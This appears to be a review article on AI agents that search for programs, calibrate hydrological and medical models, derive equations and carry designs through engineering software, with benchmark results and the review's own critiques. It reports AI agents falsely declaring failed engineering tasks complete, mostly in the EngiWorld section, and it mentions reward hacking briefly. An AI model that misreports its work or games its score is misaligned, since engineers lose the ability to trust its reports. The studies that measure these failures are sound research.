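ERA and the ensemble scored about the same where the data hardly changed. The nine cases with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, account for 20% of the total difference between them. In those nine cases, the ensemble started from badly wrong figures and had an average WIS of 189, against 88 for ERA. Bracher and Funk conclude that almost all of ERA's gain came from information the hub's teams could not have had.

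The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because ERA was 8% better even where the figures changed by only 1% to 5%. Weeks with large revisions, such as those around Christmas, may also be the hardest to forecast, so a better method could gain the most in those weeks. Running the searches again on the data available each week would separate the two effects. Until then, the 11% doesn't show that ERA forecast better than the ensemble in that season.

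ERA's other COVID-19 result, that 14 of its programs beat the ensemble, rests on three forecast dates in April 2025. On those dates, the best program had a WIS of 11.63, compared with 12.85 for the ensemble. ERA's main entry, which had the 11% gain over the season, scored 14.39, worse than the ensemble. The developers told a referee that they had chosen the dates blindly and happened to pick a weak period. With dozens of programs and only three dates, some would beat the ensemble by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the best program's result, because that program had already come second over the previous six weeks.

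Comparisons among ERA's own programs are fairer because they all used the same data. Of 26 programs that each combined two forecasting methods, 11 beat both of those methods. The successful programs often combined a simple model of past averages with one that follows recent trends.

### Forecasts submitted before the outcome was known

Submitting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome rules out such leaks. Google began doing this for influenza in November 2025, and later for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), according to Google Research (2026). *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a combination of ERA's programs matched or beat the CDC ensembles for all three diseases. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reports that Google's forecasts had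 the best average accuracy over the season for each disease.

Bracher and Funk find this performance convincing and see no conflict with their own analysis. After the first test, Google changed the method to combine several programs instead of choosing one. The ranking of forecasting methods can also change a lot between seasons.

The scoring was not fully independent, because Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, consulted on Google's project and co-authored its study. RSV had no public leaderboard in April 2026. But the hubs collect the forecasts on a fixed schedule and keep them, so other researchers can recompute the scores. These forecasts are the best evidence that ERA can match or beat human experts, though they cover only one season.

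Even matching the ensemble would be valuable, since the ensemble draws on the work of dozens of teams. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who has built forecasting models for COVID-19 and influenza, describes the time people in the field spend testing ideas, comparing methods and debugging. ERA automates much of this work.

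Repeating the searches is harder than checking the forecasts. Several referees complained that the first submission contained the programs ERA had written but not ERA itself. The developers then released a basic version of the search. One referee ran its example with only a minor problem, while another called the release inadequate because it lacked most of the prompts and the scoring software for the six benchmarks. Bracher and Funk re-analysed ERA's forecasts but did not rerun the search.

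### What the search adds

A simpler method is to ask a language model for many independent programs and keep the best. One referee wanted to know whether ERA's search does any better than this at the same cost. Aygün and colleagues therefore compared the best of 1,000 independent programs with a search of 128 programs. They did so for five language models, on batch integration and on influenza forecasting:

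| Language model | Influenza error, independent | Influenza error, search | Genomics score, independent | Genomics score, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 | 0.6306 | 0.6552 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 | 0.6129 | 0.6332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 | 0.6461 | 0.6641 |

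The influenza score is an error, so lower is better, while higher is better for genomics. Repeated experiments typically differ by about 1 in the influenza error and 0.01 in the genomics score, so the search clearly helped the two Gemini models and Mistral Medium on both tasks. The differences for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are within this variation. GPT-5's influenza error fell by 3.5 points with the search, but its results vary more than the other models', and it did slightly better on genomics without the search.

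The choice of language model mattered at least as much. Independent programs from GPT-5 had a lower influenza error than a full search with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind ERA's main results. The scores in the table come from the same data used to select the programs, so the search's advantage could be smaller on new data.

Several referees questioned whether ERA was new. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve already used language models to rewrite programs and improve a score. One referee described the term "scorable problems" as window dressing for an ordinary search over programs. The developers replied that the main novelty was beating human performance in many scientific fields, not the algorithm. In their internal comparisons, ERA and AlphaEvolve performed about equally well. This suggests that other search methods could have produced similar results without ERA's particular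 formula.

### Results in other fields

ERA's three best programs for labelling land use in satellite images beat the results in recent papers, and all three used existing types of neural network. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for forecasting all kinds of time series, ERA beat every entry on the leaderboard as of 18 May 2025 when it could write a separate program for each dataset.

After a referee objected that stronger entries had since appeared, the developers removed the claim of a state-of-the-art time-series result from the abstract. They also changed "superhuman" to "expert-level" in the introduction. The same referee had declined to recommend the revised paper, partly because most of the tests were prediction tasks, which the referee considered weak evidence that ERA "solves scientific problems".

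In another test, ERA had to predict the activity of 71,721 neurons in the brain of a larval zebrafish. Its first program beat all earlier methods except on predictions one time step ahead, and a second search produced a program that led on those too. Both programs trained in less than two hours on one graphics processor, while the best earlier method needed 36 hours on 16 processors of a more powerful type.

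The numerical test is closest to an engineer's daily work. ERA's developers collected 38 integrals that the standard integration function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, gets wrong. All have oscillating integrands and infinite ranges. ERA used half of them to improve the function, and the new version computed 17 of the other 19 to within 3%. It divides the infinite range into finite pieces, integrates each one and estimates the sum with Euler's transformation, a classical formula. Since the correct answers were known, this test amounts to code verification. People had to check every integral by hand, which limited the size of the test.

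### Problems without a usable score

ERA needs a score that a computer can calculate quickly, because it must run every program it writes. In the genomics test, it ran 500 programs in seven hours, or about 50 seconds each. If each version of a flood model took 40 minutes to run, 500 versions would take two weeks in sequence. If each version were a detailed airflow simulation that took a day, the search would take more than a year. Running versions in parallel would shorten the search but would not reduce the computing cost.

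Programs can also raise a score in ways that defeat its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. When a referee raised this risk, the developers replied that a person must read the code and check that the score measures what it should. They had done this for the examples in the paper, and had kept the final test data away from the search. In their experience, reading the code takes far less time than inventing the method. But a reader can miss mistakes that are not in the code, such as the one involving the revised hospital data.

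A program can also score well with the wrong mechanism. In a later project, ERA had to model a neural circuit in a simulated zebrafish, whose workings the researchers knew. Aygün and colleagues report in their paper's supplement that, without further information, the search produced programs that predicted the activity through statistical shortcuts. Once the researchers supplied the wiring diagram, the search recovered the real mechanism. In the test with the 71,721 neurons, a search restricted to simulations of individual nerve cells was competitive with some of the simpler methods but did not beat the best one. A search that rewards only predictive accuracy gives no preference to a white-box model, even if the engineer needs one.

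Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that designing a score for an open scientific problem takes expertise and often several attempts. They describe one case where this worked well, a search for an exact formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects in spacetime. They scored each candidate formula by its agreement with accurate numerical results at random parameter values, and the search found six solutions. The score suited the problem because numerical results were available for any parameter value and the researchers wanted a formula that matched them everywhere.

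Many engineering models can't be scored against measurements of what they predict. A dam's engineers need to know what a ten-thousand-year flood would do, but no record contains one. A model of how waste will spread through groundwater over centuries can't be scored against the outcome in time to be useful. Nobody can measure a bracket or a bridge that hasn't been built yet. A search can still improve the stiffness a solver calculates for it, but the result depends on the loads and dimensions someone entered.

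Other models have a score that covers only part of their purpose. Dorfman and Brenner report that ERA designed a solar collector, a fan of 500 triangles, to capture as much energy as possible. Energy is easy to compute, but a buyer would also care about cost, wind load and ease of cleaning. The score could include these if someone decided how much energy each is worth. Likewise, the town must decide how to weigh false alarms against missed floods before a search can optimise its warnings.

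## Choosing equations and fitting them to measurements

ERA rewrites whole programs to raise a score. In everyday modelling, engineers more often keep the equations and only calibrate their parameters. Agents have tried calibrating models of real rivers, and in other fields they have also chosen the equations.

### The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

Hydrologists usually measure how well a model fits a river's flow with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). It compares the model's squared errors with those of a flat line at the average measured flow:

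NSE = 1 − Σ(measured − modelled)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect model scores 1 and the flat line scores 0. There is no lower limit. Suppose a small flood passes the town's gauge in five hours, with these flows in cubic metres per second:

| Hour | Measured | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 22 | 40 |

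The average measured flow is 30, and the squared errors of a flat line at that average add up to 1,600. Those of model A add up to 128, so its NSE is 1 − 128/1,600 = 0.92. Model B predicts the peak at exactly the right height but an hour late. Its squared errors add up to 2,500, so its NSE is −0.56, which is worse than the flat line that predicts no flood at all. Despite its excellent score, model A predicts a peak that is a sixth too low, which could keep a forecast below the alarm level.

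### Nine language models and one hydrologist

*HydroAgent* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general language models on CREST, a flood model that the US National Weather Service uses to forecast flash floods. CREST calculates runoff across a grid of the catchment. The agent adjusts eleven parameters, such as how much water the soil can hold. Many of them interact. For example, three together determine how much of the rain runs off, and three others shape how the flood recedes.

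The agents calibrated CREST for four US rivers with catchments of 329 to 40,792 square kilometres, using about two months of flows for each. They had 20 rounds and up to 200 simulations per river, and were told to aim for an NSE of 0.8075. The expert reference was an NSE of 0.85, from an experienced hydrologist who also used DREAM, a statistical sampler that tries many sets of parameters and concentrates on those that fit well.

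Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average over the four rivers, 0.75, and the other strong models scored between 0.65 and 0.75. GPT-5.4 had the worst average, −0.16. Only Claude Opus 4.7 reached the expert reference, and only on the largest river. This result is uncertain because, according to an appendix of the same paper, no general model exceeded the threshold for a satisfactory fit on that river. Both statements can be true only if the hydrologist's fit there was far below 0.85.

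Many of the models stopped too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 stopped after one round and GPT-5.4 Pro after two, although they could clearly have improved their fits. On the smallest river, the three best models used 17.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.5 for the others. Weaker models also wasted simulations on impossible values, such as a negative share of paved ground.

The third failure affected even Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An agent would notice, for instance, that the simulated flood receded too sharply, but then adjust the flow in the river channel, even though soil moisture and leakage to groundwater control the recession in CREST. A few lines of code in the harness could enforce the full number of rounds and reject impossible values before a simulation starts, but choosing the right parameter takes knowledge of the model.

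Four rivers and one hydrologist are a small sample. The scores also measure calibration, not validation, because after every simulation the agents saw the NSE for the same weeks of flow used for scoring.

### A small specialised model

Li and colleagues argue that general language models lack grounding in hydrology, and that training a small model for the job is better than building ever larger general ones. They made HydroAgent by training Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in two stages. They first trained it to imitate 2,576 excerpts from earlier calibrations, then used reinforcement learning on ten other rivers, with higher rewards for higher NSE.

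| Catchment (km²) | NSE before training | After imitation only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 329 | 0.65 | −17.53 | 0.68 |
| 2,033 | −0.15 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 3,209 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 40,792 | −1.41 | −2.27 | −0.84 |
| Mean | −0.14 | −4.79 | 0.22 |

The paper gives the final mean as 0.20. The difference comes from the smallest river, where the paper reports 0.68 in one place and 0.61 in another. If 0.61 is correct, training made the fit on that river slightly worse.

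Both means are far below Sonnet 4.6's 0.75. The largest river, whose catchment is about 17 times the size of any that HydroAgent was trained on, accounts for much of the gap. Without that river, HydroAgent's mean is 0.58, up from 0.28 before training. But a hydrologist couldn't use the calibration for the largest river, however little it cost. On the smallest river, the error in the size of the flood peak grew by 163% even though NSE rose slightly, and a town needs accurate peaks for its flood warnings.

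The paper describes the 2,576 excerpts as expert calibrations, but they came from 73 runs by GPT-5, which never achieved a positive NSE on the four test rivers. The researchers discarded GPT-5's worst runs, but the small model still learned from another language model, not from hydrologists. After this stage, the small model ran only one to four simulations per river before stopping. Reinforcement learning brought this back up to 12 to 17.

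The results are evidence that practice with a simulator improves a small language model, but not that small models are the better choice. Before this practice, Qwen3-4B had already reached 0.65 on the smallest river after running 13 simulations, while GPT-5 stayed below zero. This suggests that persistence matters a great deal, and a harness that forces a general model to use all its rounds would be a simpler remedy to test first.

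### Language models against ordinary optimisers

An optimiser limited to the same 200 simulations would be a useful comparison for the CREST agents, because it costs almost nothing to run. Results from other water models are mixed. In one test, DeepSeek-R1 calibrated a hydrological model almost optimally within 200 iterations, while two standard optimisers took more than 1,200 and more than 2,200. Four other language models did worse than the optimisers. Teuber reports in *Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Autonomous Calibration of Urban Drainage Models* that agents calibrated a drainage model about as well as an automatic routine. She thinks the advantage is that people who can't program could use the system by chatting with it.

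The most detailed comparison comes from medicine. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) calibrated a ten-parameter model of anal cancer to reproduce the measured number of cancers at each age. Each parameter is the yearly probability, for one age group, that a precancerous lesion disappears.

In each round, the language model Qwen3.6 27B received all earlier attempts with their errors for every age group, a description of the parameters, and a summary of the simulation's code. It returned ten new values and a short explanation, and the harness ran the simulation. The researchers compared this with Nelder–Mead, a classical search method, and with BAxUS, a modern method that builds a statistical estimate of the error to decide which values to try next. They ran each method ten times.

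On average, the language model needed 16 simulations, BAxUS 110 and Nelder–Mead 486. The language model's median error was about 27 times lower than BAxUS's. The simulated output matched the data closely, but the fitted probabilities jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, which is medically implausible. The researchers therefore added the condition that the probability must never rise with age, which for the language model took a sentence in the prompt. With this condition, the language model's error was about the same as BAxUS's, and it still needed 16 simulations compared with 110.

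A language model is unusually well suited to fitting this cancer model. If the cancer model predicts too many cancers at some age, lesions in that age group should disappear more often, and the prompt explains this. In CREST, by contrast, one parameter changes the whole simulated flood, and another can partly undo the effect.

BAxUS also had less information, because it received only the total error. A least-squares optimiser, which uses the separate error for each age group, would be a fairer comparison. It could measure the effect of all ten parameters in eleven simulations and would need only a few more if the model's output changes smoothly with the parameters.

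The language model took four to seven times as long as BAxUS on the researchers' computer. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues recommend their method mainly for models that take minutes to run, where 94 fewer simulations save more time than the language model uses. The method would therefore suit an airflow simulation, but not a simple rainfall-runoff model that runs in a fraction of a second.

### Recalling a law and finding a new one

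Calibration can't correct a model that has the wrong equations. In *From Data to Theory*, Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026) let an agent supply the equation too. The language model, GPT-4 or GPT-5, writes an equation from memory and turns it into code. A least-squares routine then finds the constants, and the agent judges the fit.

The agent succeeded with two laws that every materials engineer learns. One is the Hall–Petch equation, by which a metal with smaller grains is stronger:

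strength = σ₀ + *k* / √(grain size)

With data for a magnesium alloy, both language models produced this equation with the same constants. Their fit had an *R*² of 0.95, which researchers usually compute with the same formula as the NSE. The models did equally well with the Paris law for the growth of fatigue cracks. But the sample prompt for the first task includes the instruction to fit the data "using the Hall-Petch equation", so the agent recalled a law it had been given by name and did not work out from the data which law applied.

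Recall was less reliable for Kuhn's equation, which predicts an energy gap in chain-like organic molecules:

gap = *h*²(*N* + 1) / (8*mL*²) + *V*₀(1 − 1/*N*)

Here *N* is the number of electrons that can move along the chain, *L* is the chain's length, *h* is Planck's constant and *m* is the electron's mass. Only *V*₀, the gap of an endless chain, has to be fitted. From memory, both language models left out the factor (1 − 1/*N*), and GPT-4 also wrote *N* instead of *N* + 1. When the agent could look the equation up in a paper, GPT-5 found the complete form, but GPT-4 again left out the factor.

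The omission was hard to detect from the fit, since the equation GPT-4 wrote from memory had an *R*² of 0.9764 and the complete equation had 0.9770. The missing factor is close to 1 for long molecules, and a small change in *V*₀ makes up for most of the difference. An engineer who applied the incomplete equation to much shorter molecules would get larger errors.

GPT-5, working from memory, and GPT-4, working from the paper, arrived at the same incomplete equation and fitted it to the same data. With only one constant to fit, the best *R*² should be the same, but the published values are 0.9712 and 0.9764. At least one of the programs probably computed something other than the equation the agent reported.

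Alfred and Sundararaghavan then gave the agent Kuhn's equation to extend, so that it would describe how the gap changes when the molecule is stretched or compressed. Nobody had published such an equation. Both language models gave different equations from run to run, and sometimes none. The example in the paper multiplies *V*₀ by 1 + 2.5*ε*(1 − *ε*/0.25), where *ε* is the strain, the relative change in length. In the data, the gap is largest at a strain of 25%. This factor is largest at 12.5% and has returned to 1 at 25%, so the equation misses the peak, the main feature it was supposed to describe.

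Newer language models may reproduce more equations in full from memory, but that would not show that they can find new ones. LLM-SRBench tests this more directly, with 239 problems designed so that memorised formulas don't help. Alfred and Sundararaghavan report that the best system recovered the exact formula in 31.5% of them. When a problem has no known answer, an equation would be convincing if several independent runs produced it and it predicted the measurements for molecules left out of the fit.

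### Epidemic models from a written description

In much practical modelling, the modeller combines familiar parts to suit the case, which is more than recall but less than discovery. EpiAgent, which Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026) present in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, builds epidemic models this way. Epidemiologists often divide a population into compartments, such as susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people, and write equations for how fast people move between them.

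EpiAgent starts from a written scenario. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, draws a graph of the compartments with an arrow for every permitted move. If the scenario says that immunity fades, for example, the graph needs a path from recovered back to susceptible. EpiAgent then checks the graph and rejects impossible moves, such as susceptible people dying of a disease they never caught. After this check, another language model, GPT-4.1, turns the graph into code. An ordinary optimiser calibrates the parameters. Further checks confirm that no compartment becomes negative, that people don't vanish from the population and that cumulative deaths never fall.

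When Datta and colleagues removed the graph check, wrong graphs led to wrong projections in more than 87% of cases. In some of the remaining cases, calibration made up for the wrong structure and the curves looked right. Such a model is more dangerous than one whose projections are visibly wrong, because health officials would use it to compare policies even though it has the causes wrong.

The main test used six COVID-19 scenarios, which combined three vaccination policies with low or high immune escape (a new variant's ability to infect people who are already immune). In the model, infections fell with more vaccination and rose with higher immune escape. Any epidemiologist would expect both effects, so the test shows that EpiAgent applied the scenarios' assumptions but provides little evidence of whether its numbers are right.

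The average error in fitting national data fell by 80% when the rates of infection and recovery could change over time, and using a neural network to set these rates halved the remaining error. But letting the rates vary also makes it easier for a wrong graph to fit the data. EpiAgent keeps the rates constant by default. It can assemble a standard textbook model, and an epidemiologist can use the graph to check how the model was assembled without reading the code.

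### When the agent decides what to compare

In all these tests, researchers decided what counted as success. In *HydroMind*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2026) left that to the agent as well. They gave Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) data and four open questions about hydrological models. One was how to use reservoir releases to improve the simulated flow downstream. Another was whether recent flow measurements work better as an input to a neural network or as a correction to its internal state. The agent chose the models, the test periods and the measures of fit, and decided when it had finished.

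The agent answered every question with three harnesses. The first was plain Codex. The second added HydroMind's modelling tools, which include 84 ready-made models and store the settings and predictions of every run. The third kept those tools and added a research procedure that requires the agent to write a research design before running anything and to record each later change. The researchers then recomputed every claim that one model or method was better than or similar to another.

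| Harness | Claims | Claims that did not hold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| With modelling tools | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| With tools and research procedure | 41 | 2 | 5% |

All 13 failed claims presented a difference that could have been due to chance. For one of them, the code also compared groups other than those named in the claim. The agent's main weakness was therefore in concluding too much from the results, rather than in building or fitting the models.

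The agent wrote down in advance what a result had to achieve when it had the research procedure, but never without it. It also showed good judgement when one neural network ran out of memory. It recognised that using smaller batches of data for that network alone would make the comparison unfair, so it halved the batch size for all the networks and repeated nine training runs.

The effect of the procedure is less certain than the fall from 30% to 5% suggests. Each harness attempted each question only once, and claims from the same attempt are not independent. Ten of the 13 failures concerned the reservoir, where the share of failed claims fell from six of nine with plain Codex to two of five with the full procedure. Two questions produced no failures with any harness. Fang and colleagues also developed the software they tested, though they offer free licences.

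This agent could carry a modelling study through to the end, whereas some of the CREST agents stopped after a single round. But the tasks and language models were different. Fang and colleagues also tested only whether the agent's claims followed from its own results, not whether its models were as good as a hydrologist's. Hydrologists don't provide a fixed standard either, because human modellers have produced widely differing predictions for the same catchment.

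The agent also had to decide how large an improvement is worth reporting. For the question about recent flow measurements, it required a statistically significant median gain in NSE of at least 0.01. With 531 catchments in the data, even a very small gain can be significant. A town with one river would want to know whether the gain makes its warnings earlier or more reliable.

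## Carrying a design through several engineering tools

An engineer can analyse a bracket in one program, but making the bracket usually takes several. A designer draws it in computer-aided design (CAD) software, an analyst computes the stresses in a finite element program, and manufacturing software turns the final shape into movements of a cutting tool. Each program has its own file format, so the design is exported from one and imported into the next, a transfer called a handoff.

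A design can lose information when it moves from one program to another. Some drawing files store lengths as bare numbers. If the designer worked in millimetres and the next program reads the numbers as inches, a bracket becomes 25.4 times as long in every direction and more than 16,000 times as heavy. People notice an error of that size, but a lost assumption is harder to see. The exported shape shows where a hole is, but not that the designer put it there to keep a screw away from a cable.

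Changes also have to reach every program. If the analyst asks for a thicker arm, both the drawing and the cutting path must change. A path computed from the old drawing will produce the old bracket without any error message. Each additional step also adds a chance of failure. An agent that gets each of four steps right 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time.

### 1,301 tasks in 26 applications

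*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do such work. It has 1,301 tasks in 26 applications, including SolidWorks for CAD, Abaqus for finite element analysis, KiCad for circuit boards and Revit for buildings. Experts took the tasks from user guides, forums and textbooks and built a reference solution for each. The agent types commands and scripts in 691 tasks and works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard in the other 610.

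After each run, a checking program reopens the delivered files and checks properties such as the width of a part, the load in a simulation or the connections on a circuit board. It doesn't compare the files with the reference solution, because many designs can meet the same requirements. In most tasks, one failed check means a score of zero. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one task because it left 3.7 cubic millimetres of material in a hole, where the limit was 0.1. Design optimisation tasks give partial scores for quality, but only to designs that meet every constraint.

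The checking programs accepted all 96 reference solutions in a random sample, after some repairs, and rejected all 42 deliberately flawed submissions. But those 42 either were empty or contained a report without the design files, so this test shows little about how well the programs detect subtle flaws.

Seven language models attempted a sample of 306 tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. The other five scored between 16.7 and 26.3. All seven scored zero on 129 of the tasks. The models did worst with manufacturing software, where none scored above 12.5.

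| What the task adds | Claude Opus 5's score | Share of single-application score kept, all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one given application) | 50.3 | 100% |
| Reading engineering drawings | 66.7 | 68% |
| Optimising a design | 32.8 | 64% |
| Choosing the application | 25.0 | 30% |
| Coordinating several applications | 8.3 | 11% |

The last column compares tasks that share the same language model, application and interface. Otherwise, drawings would seem to make tasks easier, because the tasks with drawings use applications that agents handle well.

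Only 6 of the 168 runs that needed several applications succeeded, and the agent typed commands in all six. None of the 84 runs in which it used a mouse and keyboard succeeded.

The growing number of steps could explain much of this drop. On average, agents completed 46% of the command-line tasks in a single application. If every stage of a project were as hard as one of these tasks, and failures were independent, agents would complete 21% of projects with two applications, 10% with three and 5% with four. They completed 7% of the command-line projects, which used two to four applications, so the handoffs may have added few errors. But a stage of a project may be easier than a complete task, in which case the handoffs would account for more of the failures.

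### The same four targets with a free choice of tools

Four tasks allow a more direct comparison because Gao and colleagues gave the agents two versions of each. Each task is to design a housing or mount for a circuit board. One must hold a board with two heaters for calibrating a thermal camera and leave at least 99% of the opening above each heater clear.

The prescribed version fixes the tools and their order. The agent extracts the board's dimensions with KiCad, builds the housing in OpenSCAD, assembles the parts and checks the clearances in FreeCAD, and renders a picture in Blender. It must deliver 18 files, including the intermediate results and a log of the programs it used. In the free version, the agent starts on a computer without engineering software, chooses what to install, and delivers a single file with the finished assembly.

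All 28 runs of the prescribed version failed, while 13 of the 28 free runs succeeded:

| Task | Successes, prescribed tools (of 7) | Successes, free choice (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 02 | 0 | 0 |
| 04 | 0 | 3 |
| 05 | 0 | 6 |
| 09 | 0 | 4 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that handoffs are the main obstacle. The comparison does show that agents can often design these housings, so a lack of geometric skill cannot explain 28 failures. But the prescribed version differs in its paperwork as well as its handoffs. On the thermal camera mount, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed because its log was 478 bytes, below the 500-byte minimum, and Qwen3.8 Max ran out of turns before delivering the log. The checking program never checked either agent's geometry. When free to choose their tools, both agents built the mount with FreeCAD scripts and passed.

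A fairer test would prescribe the four programs but check only the final assembly, or let the agent choose its tools and still require all 18 files. Real projects need intermediate files because other people work from them, but a client would be unlikely to reject a design because a log was 22 bytes too short.

Gao and colleagues also describe four failed projects in detail, and only two failed at a handoff. In one, the agent imported a drawing of a heat sink at the wrong scale. It corrected the units, but the error came back when the program crashed and the agent imported the drawing again. The agent then kept trying to mesh the distorted shape until it had used all 300 turns. In the other, the agent delivered all 18 files but misnamed the table column that gave the diameter of the mounting holes. A colleague would have understood the column immediately, but the checking program could not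 read it.

The other two failures happened inside one application. An agent trying to edit a text label selected and deleted the whole drawing. Another entered a load as a pressure of 11.111 megapascals on an end face of 30 by 3 millimetres. This gives the required 1,000 newtons, but the run failed because the task asked for a force.

Stronger agents usually declared the task complete even when they had failed. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87% of its failed runs, and Claude Opus 5 in 74%. In a project, the next program then receives a faulty file that the agent has reported as finished.

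### Parts that fit and changes that spread

A newer language model has similar trouble where parts meet. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra engineering drawings and asked it to produce solid shapes. In three cases, several parts had to fit together. The parts could be assembled in one case, overlapped in another, and had missing structures and wrong dimensions in the third.

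They also tested whether designs survive later changes. GPT-6 Astra received 11 finished shapes and had to rebuild each as an editable design, in which an engineer can change one dimension and the rest of the design adjusts. Only 4 of the 11 were valid at first and survived all ten prescribed changes. With the others, an engineer could later break the design by changing a dimension, even without making a mistake.

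One remedy is to keep the design in a shared record controlled by ordinary code. *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this for the combustion chambers of small rocket engines. Propellant flow, cooling channels, injector and wall stresses all depend on one another, so changing the ratio of fuel to oxidiser also changes how much heat the cooling channels must remove. The record stores every value with its unit, source and revision number. When a value changes, the program marks every result that depends on it as outdated and lists the calculations to repeat, in order. It also prevents a solver from starting with an outdated file, even if the file is intact.

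In their example, the agent searched for cooling channels that met the limits and found none. An engineer then approved a different operating point, and the agent continued from there to a complete preliminary design. In three scenarios, He and colleagues tested the mechanism that blocks outdated files. Each scenario ended before a solver started. The tests show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how many errors it would prevent in real projects. The record would help with the wrong column name only if somebody had defined the columns beforehand.

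Benchmarks leave out the start of a project, when somebody has to find out what the client wants. *CADWorld* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks in FreeCAD, acknowledges that it gives agents explicit goals and all the source files they need, while real customers often have incomplete designs and requirements that still need clarifying.

### Simulink models with many connected parts

Parts have to work together even when a project stays within one program. In MathWorks' Simulink, engineers build models as diagrams. Each block represents a component or a calculation, and the lines between blocks carry signals. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) gave agents 101 written specifications for Simulink models in ten fields, from robotics to biomedical systems.

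One specification is for an electric aircraft whose range depends on its battery and payload. A larger battery stores more energy but also makes the aircraft heavier. A model that included only the first effect would run without error but overestimate the range.

Each Simulink model is scored only if the agent delivers a file, the file runs, and the diagram contains the required components and connections. Models that pass these checks get scores for up to six qualities, such as accuracy, robustness and recovery after a disturbance. They are tested in about six simulated scenarios per task, including faults and extreme conditions that the agents did not see in advance. The total is a weighted geometric mean, so one very low score lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. With equal weights, five scores of 90 and one of 10 would give 62 instead of 77.

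The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness, scored 42.86, and GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 41.72. The experts' reference models averaged 96.01. Claude delivered a file in 95% of runs, the file ran in 86%, and 77% passed all three gates. Claude's models that passed averaged about 56, so it lost points both on runs that failed a gate and on runs that passed.

These scores agree well with human judgement. Two experts rated 30 of Claude's models without seeing the scores, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the scores. Resemblance to the reference was a poor guide to quality. Seven of 39 models with nearly the same structure as the reference scored zero, while some other models with a very different structure scored above 80.

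Experts also reviewed the readability of the 31 models that scored at least 70 in one set of Claude's runs. They judged eight severely disordered, with overlapping blocks and lines that were hard to trace. The layout doesn't affect the solver's result, but an engineer must understand the diagram before modifying the model. Zhang and colleagues removed all the overlaps by moving blocks and lines, without changing how the models worked, so this fault is much easier to repair than a wrong connection.

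Another test shows how much agents depend on running what they build. On ten tasks that Claude had done well, its average score was 78.46. When it could build and compile models but not simulate them, the score fell to 7.88, and it delivered a file in only 53% of runs. Choosing tasks with good results probably inflated the first score, but that is unlikely to account for the 70-point drop. An agent that exports a part without opening it in the next program has a similar handicap.

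### A floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine

A success from August 2026 is surprising given these results. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called The AI Engineer that designed a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than the 278 tonnes of TuQiang, a Chinese demonstration project, which amounts to 450 tonnes less for the whole foundation. More than 200 researchers and engineers had worked on TuQiang for two years.

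The China Classification Society granted approval in principle to the new design. Classification societies set technical rules for ships and offshore structures and check designs against them.

The system's language model first turns written requirements into a specification. The requirements cover the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the society's rules. The system takes its initial layout from a published reference foundation.

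The next step, topology optimisation, determines where the foundation needs material. The system divides the available space into a mesh of elements and computes how much strain energy each one stores under load. It then removes elements that contribute little and adds material where stress is high, keeping to a fixed amount of material. It repeats this until the stiffness of the structure hardly changes.

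The system then enlarges the resulting skeleton for the 20-megawatt turbine. It keeps the vertical dimensions and multiplies the horizontal ones by

√(target power / original power),

because a turbine's power grows with the area that its rotor sweeps. Going from 5 to 20 megawatts, for example, would double the widths and spacings of the columns. An optimiser adjusts this factor to save steel, on condition that the wind tilts the foundation by no more than 5°. The tilt follows from

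tan(tilt) = thrust × hub height / restoring stiffness,

where the stiffness increases if the columns are wider or farther apart.

The system then chooses the diameter and wall thickness of every tube. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate designs moves step by step towards the best ones found so far. It looks for the lightest structure that meets the limits on tilt, strength and fatigue. To avoid resonance, the structure's natural frequency must also stay away from the frequencies at which the rotor turns and the blades pass the tower. The search runs for up to 100 generations with a fast approximate calculation.

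A slower program, Zwind, simulates wind, waves, mooring lines and turbine control together, in normal operation and in extreme seas. If a mesh fails, a solver stops or a stress is too high, the system picks a remedy from a predefined set and repeats the phase.

Finally, an automated reviewer gives the design a score from 0 to 100:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Steel per megawatt | 30% |
| Cost per kilowatt | 25% |
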